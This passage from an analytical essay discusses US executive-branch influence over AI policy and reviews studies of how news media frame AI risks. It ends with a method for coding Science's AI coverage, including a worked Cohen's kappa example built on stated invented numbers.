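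The US government influences AI through tools that people don't usually call regulation. Das Goetheanum's *Who Determines the Future of AI?*, a summary of the editorial, cites the Commerce Department's purchase of just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A shareholder of that size can influence where a company builds its factories and what it makes. Visa rules affect who can work in American laboratories, and research funding affects which questions they study. The order against state laws is another such tool, because it moves power from the states to Washington.

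Nelson explained why this matters a week later, at an event recorded in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026). When an agency writes a formal rule, it typically must publish a proposal and accept public comments, and people can challenge the rule in court. Nelson called these safeguards deeply imperfect, but a decision to buy shares in a company or refuse a visa lacks them entirely. If people believe that the government has withdrawn from AI, they also stop looking for the places where it is exercising power.

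The obvious objection is that this use of "regulation" covers almost everything a government does, including issuing visas and funding research, which every administration does. Neither obliges an AI company to test a model or compensate someone it has harmed, and the rules on testing and compensation have become weaker. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes the December order on these grounds, describing a regulatory vacuum where Nelson sees heavy-handed government.

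Nelson's best reply is that the two descriptions are compatible, because the government can give up rules that protect the public from companies while gaining power over those companies. She told the Data & Society audience that the administration had constrained agencies that were examining fraudulent claims about AI, market concentration and employment discrimination. She worries that the remaining power is harder to see and contest. Still, "deregulation" fairly describes what happened to those protections, even if it describes the whole policy poorly.

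Supporters of the December order would add that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but Congress could write one in public. Nelson also rejects the assumption that rules and innovation are opposed, and called governance an essential component of AI innovation in an earlier essay, *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*.

A harder problem for Nelson is that Biden also governed AI by executive order. She led the work on the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which informed the 2023 order (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*). That order imposed reporting duties without a new vote in Congress, and one signature ended them. Biden's approach differed in degree, since his order published its thresholds and sent some of its measures, such as reports on foreign customers of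 cloud computing companies, through proposed regulations. But anyone who objects to presidents governing AI by executive order has some reason to object to both presidents' approaches.

Events since January only partly fit the editorial. A secret framework, run partly by an intelligence agency and discussed in private with the companies it covers, is close to what Nelson described. The accord also came without public comment or any role for the courts. But both are voluntary, and a president who tells companies to police themselves is not regulating them heavily in the ordinary sense. Companies may find it hard to refuse a White House that also controls their visas and chip exports, but that would be pressure rather than regulation, and there is little public evidence so far of how much they feel.

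The two *Science* articles, both signed by Nelson, agree on a good deal but differ on what would make a policy acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues treat missing evidence as a reason to gather more, and to be careful in the meantime about which measures to impose. They address "policy-makers" in general and say little about which ones should be in charge. Nelson's argument is about who should be in charge, and it does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be, because people would be entitled to notice, a chance to comment and access to the courts even if every model were harmless.

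Bommasani and colleagues might respond differently from Nelson to a state AI law passed after open debate but on thin evidence. They would have reason to ask what the law was based on and whether it would produce better information, while Nelson would have reason to defend the state's right to pass it and to ask why a task force in Washington should be trying to get rid of it.

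## What research on press framing shows

Researchers have analyzed thousands of news articles about AI since ChatGPT appeared, but apparently none from *Science*'s news section. Their results still provide useful background for the journal's stories, and anyone who wants to measure its coverage directly can learn from their methods, including a few mistakes.

### What news outlets emphasize

Danger became a bigger part of AI news after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared articles from the six months before the launch with articles from the six months after. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, but not *Science*. Software labeled the situations described in each sentence that mentioned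 AI, for example a warning with a speaker and a topic. Linguists also call these situations "frames", but they are much narrower than Entman's. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Part of that rise may come from the counting method. Articles after the launch mentioned AI 11.8 times on average, up from 8.8, so each had more chances to receive a danger label. But danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which longer discussions of AI would not explain.

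Two annotators also read 400 sentences that already had a danger label. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, and vague threats roughly doubled. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it includes almost none of the coverage that followed. It also leaves out subscription newspapers such as The New York Times.

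Extinction was a minor theme in news coverage over a longer period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.24% covered existential risks. The figure was 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones.

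Even 7.24% is probably too high. As a test, two of the researchers had labeled 1,060 harms by hand and classed 38 as existential. The model found about 36 of the 38 but also put about 12 other harms in the category. If it made similar mistakes elsewhere, the true share is nearer 6%. The printed instructions to the model also define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition. Judging by its test results, the model seems to have relied on the category's name instead.

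*Science* is unlikely to be in this sample because the researchers dropped every site that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check classes as "pro-science", a label that would suit the journal. They also could not retrieve most of the remaining articles, often because of paywalls.

Six months later, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared 12,385 articles from six countries, using seven categories of risk. Their list of the largest outlets does not include *Science*. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in about 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones, while British outlets most often covered malicious use (38%). The articles came from the same database and period as those in the first study, so neither study independently confirms the other.

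Left- and right-leaning American outlets framed the same categories differently. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. But the right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down people of color. The two groups were concerned about different victims and would presumably want different remedies. Under AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots and right-leaning ones about human extinction. The right-leaning sample is narrow, since three websites (Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller) supplied roughly three-quarters of its articles.

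A negative story about AI may also just reflect how negative the outlet's news is overall. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to infer the moral of 8,924 AI articles from 12 major news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news was more negative in general, and its AI articles were less negative than its articles on other subjects (33.1% against 40.8%). When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the 15.1-point gap shrank to 5 points.

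That adjustment may go too far, since a warning about AI can be what makes an article negative. Comparing coverage of AI with coverage of other subjects is more useful. If *Science*'s reporters sound worried about AI, it matters whether they sound equally worried about gene editing.

### Whether there are two camps

The safety and ethics camps argue in public as if they were separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether they also write papers separately. They gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and classified the authors by the keywords in their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if researchers in the two groups had chosen co-authors at random.

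However, the headline figure of 83.1% appears to describe only authors who had kept to one field, which would leave out about half of the people. The analysis covers 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a "mixed" record, with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own side. Those two percentages match the headline figure exactly if one ignores every collaboration that involved a mixed author. For every 100 links between the two sides, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within one side.

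Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures shows less division between safety and ethics researchers. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five steps. That is less than the 21.5% they would expect if the labels made no difference, but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, who are not a tight group by this measure.

The safety label also covers people outside the safety camp. Its keywords include robustness, interpretability and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards), so it includes people who make today's systems more reliable and may never think about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of this practical safety work.

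Co-authorship can show which researchers work together, and so who is likely to pick up whose methods, but not what they believe. People write papers together because they share a laboratory, a supervisor or a grant. Two colleagues who publish together every year may disagree completely about AI risk, and a lawyer and an engineer who fully agree about it may never have a reason to write a paper together.

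*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, a sensible position that spokespeople on either side of the debate tend not to express.

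Field found two clusters of opinion, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. These don't match the split between safety and ethics. Hanna and Bender would presumably choose "tool", but so would an engineer who wants to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, and they would be unlikely to see each other as allies. The survey is limited because only 10% of the people Field emailed took part, about ten participants were safety researchers, and none of the nine statements they rated was about bias or exploitation.

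"Two camps" is therefore a fair description of the public quarrel and a rough guide to who publishes with whom, but a poor way to classify individual researchers. A reporter who interviews one person from each camp will find a real disagreement but may miss the many researchers who work on both kinds of problem or hold some of each side's views.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The ethics camp claims that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and one study has tested this directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used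 ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in all groups of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

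One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by luck. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and was partly an attempt to replicate the earlier results, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within what chance could produce. The earlier drop therefore looks like a fluke, though a small effect is still possible.

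The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence on the version that Richards and colleagues defended, which is about laws, money and institutional attention. Participants can rate two risks nine out of ten without having to choose between them, as a legislature with time for one AI bill must. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

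Allaham and colleagues found that only about 7% of news articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risk, so the topic can't have crowded out everything else. But they pooled almost three years of news, so a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated would barely change that figure. Nobody has yet measured whether warnings about existential risk shifted research funding or legislators' time, which would be a better test of crowding out.

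### How to measure *Science*'s coverage

Anyone with access to *Science*'s archive could answer many of the questions that secondhand descriptions of its stories leave open. The first step is to collect every news-section story since the launch of ChatGPT that mentions AI, chatbots, language models or the main AI companies, excluding editorials, Policy Forum articles and research papers. A search like this returns many irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman started with 48,201 articles, including some about Air India, and kept fewer than a fifth. Two people should read the results and keep the stories that have AI risk or regulation as a main subject. They should also collect the section's stories on another disputed technology, such as gene editing, for comparison.

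They need the full text, not summaries like MIT's notice of Robert F. Service's story. For each story, the coders (the people who classify the stories) would record three things:

- **Problem:** the main danger in the story, which may be a future catastrophe, a harm that is already happening, or something else, as in Elizabeth Finkel's story on AI consciousness. They should note separately whom or what the story blames.
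- **Sources:** everyone the reporter quotes or paraphrases, their employer, and what they say about the danger. Coders should not assign people to a camp by reputation, or because they signed the pause letter.
- **Remedy:** each measure in the story, who proposes it, and whether it is a binding law, a voluntary commitment or more research. "None" is also an answer, and probably a common one.

Two coders should work separately and then check how often they agree. This table uses invented numbers for an example in which they classify the main problem in 40 stories.

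| | Coder B: catastrophe | Coder B: present harm | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: catastrophe | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Coder A: present harm | 2 | 14 | 2 | 18 |
| Coder A: other | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 10 | 40 |

The coders agree on 10 + 14 + 8 = 32 stories, or 80%. But they would agree on some stories even if they assigned the labels at random. Each of them used "catastrophe" 12 times in 40, so by chance they would both choose it for 12 × 12 / 40 = 3.6 stories. The same sum gives 8.1 for present harm and 2.5 for other, a total of 14.2. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

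(32 − 14.2) / (40 − 14.2) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.69 is decent but could be better. Kappa is easy to confuse with the percentage of cases on which annotators agree. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for a check on 120 papers, but their annotators seem to have agreed on 111 of them, or 92.5%, so the reported figure is probably that percentage.

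Four of the eight disagreements in the table are between catastrophe and present harm, perhaps over stories about AI-assisted hacking, which is already happening and could get much worse. The coders should write a rule for such cases and test it on stories they have not read. They would then do the same for sources and remedies, which need their own agreement scores.

High agreement does not prove that the categories are right. Allaham and colleagues reached 0.97 on a similar measure, but the two annotators were also co-authors, and the definitions changed during coding. For *Science*, the coders should be people who did not write the rules. It would also help to choose one coder sympathetic to each camp, because two people who share an assumption can agree perfectly and both be wrong.
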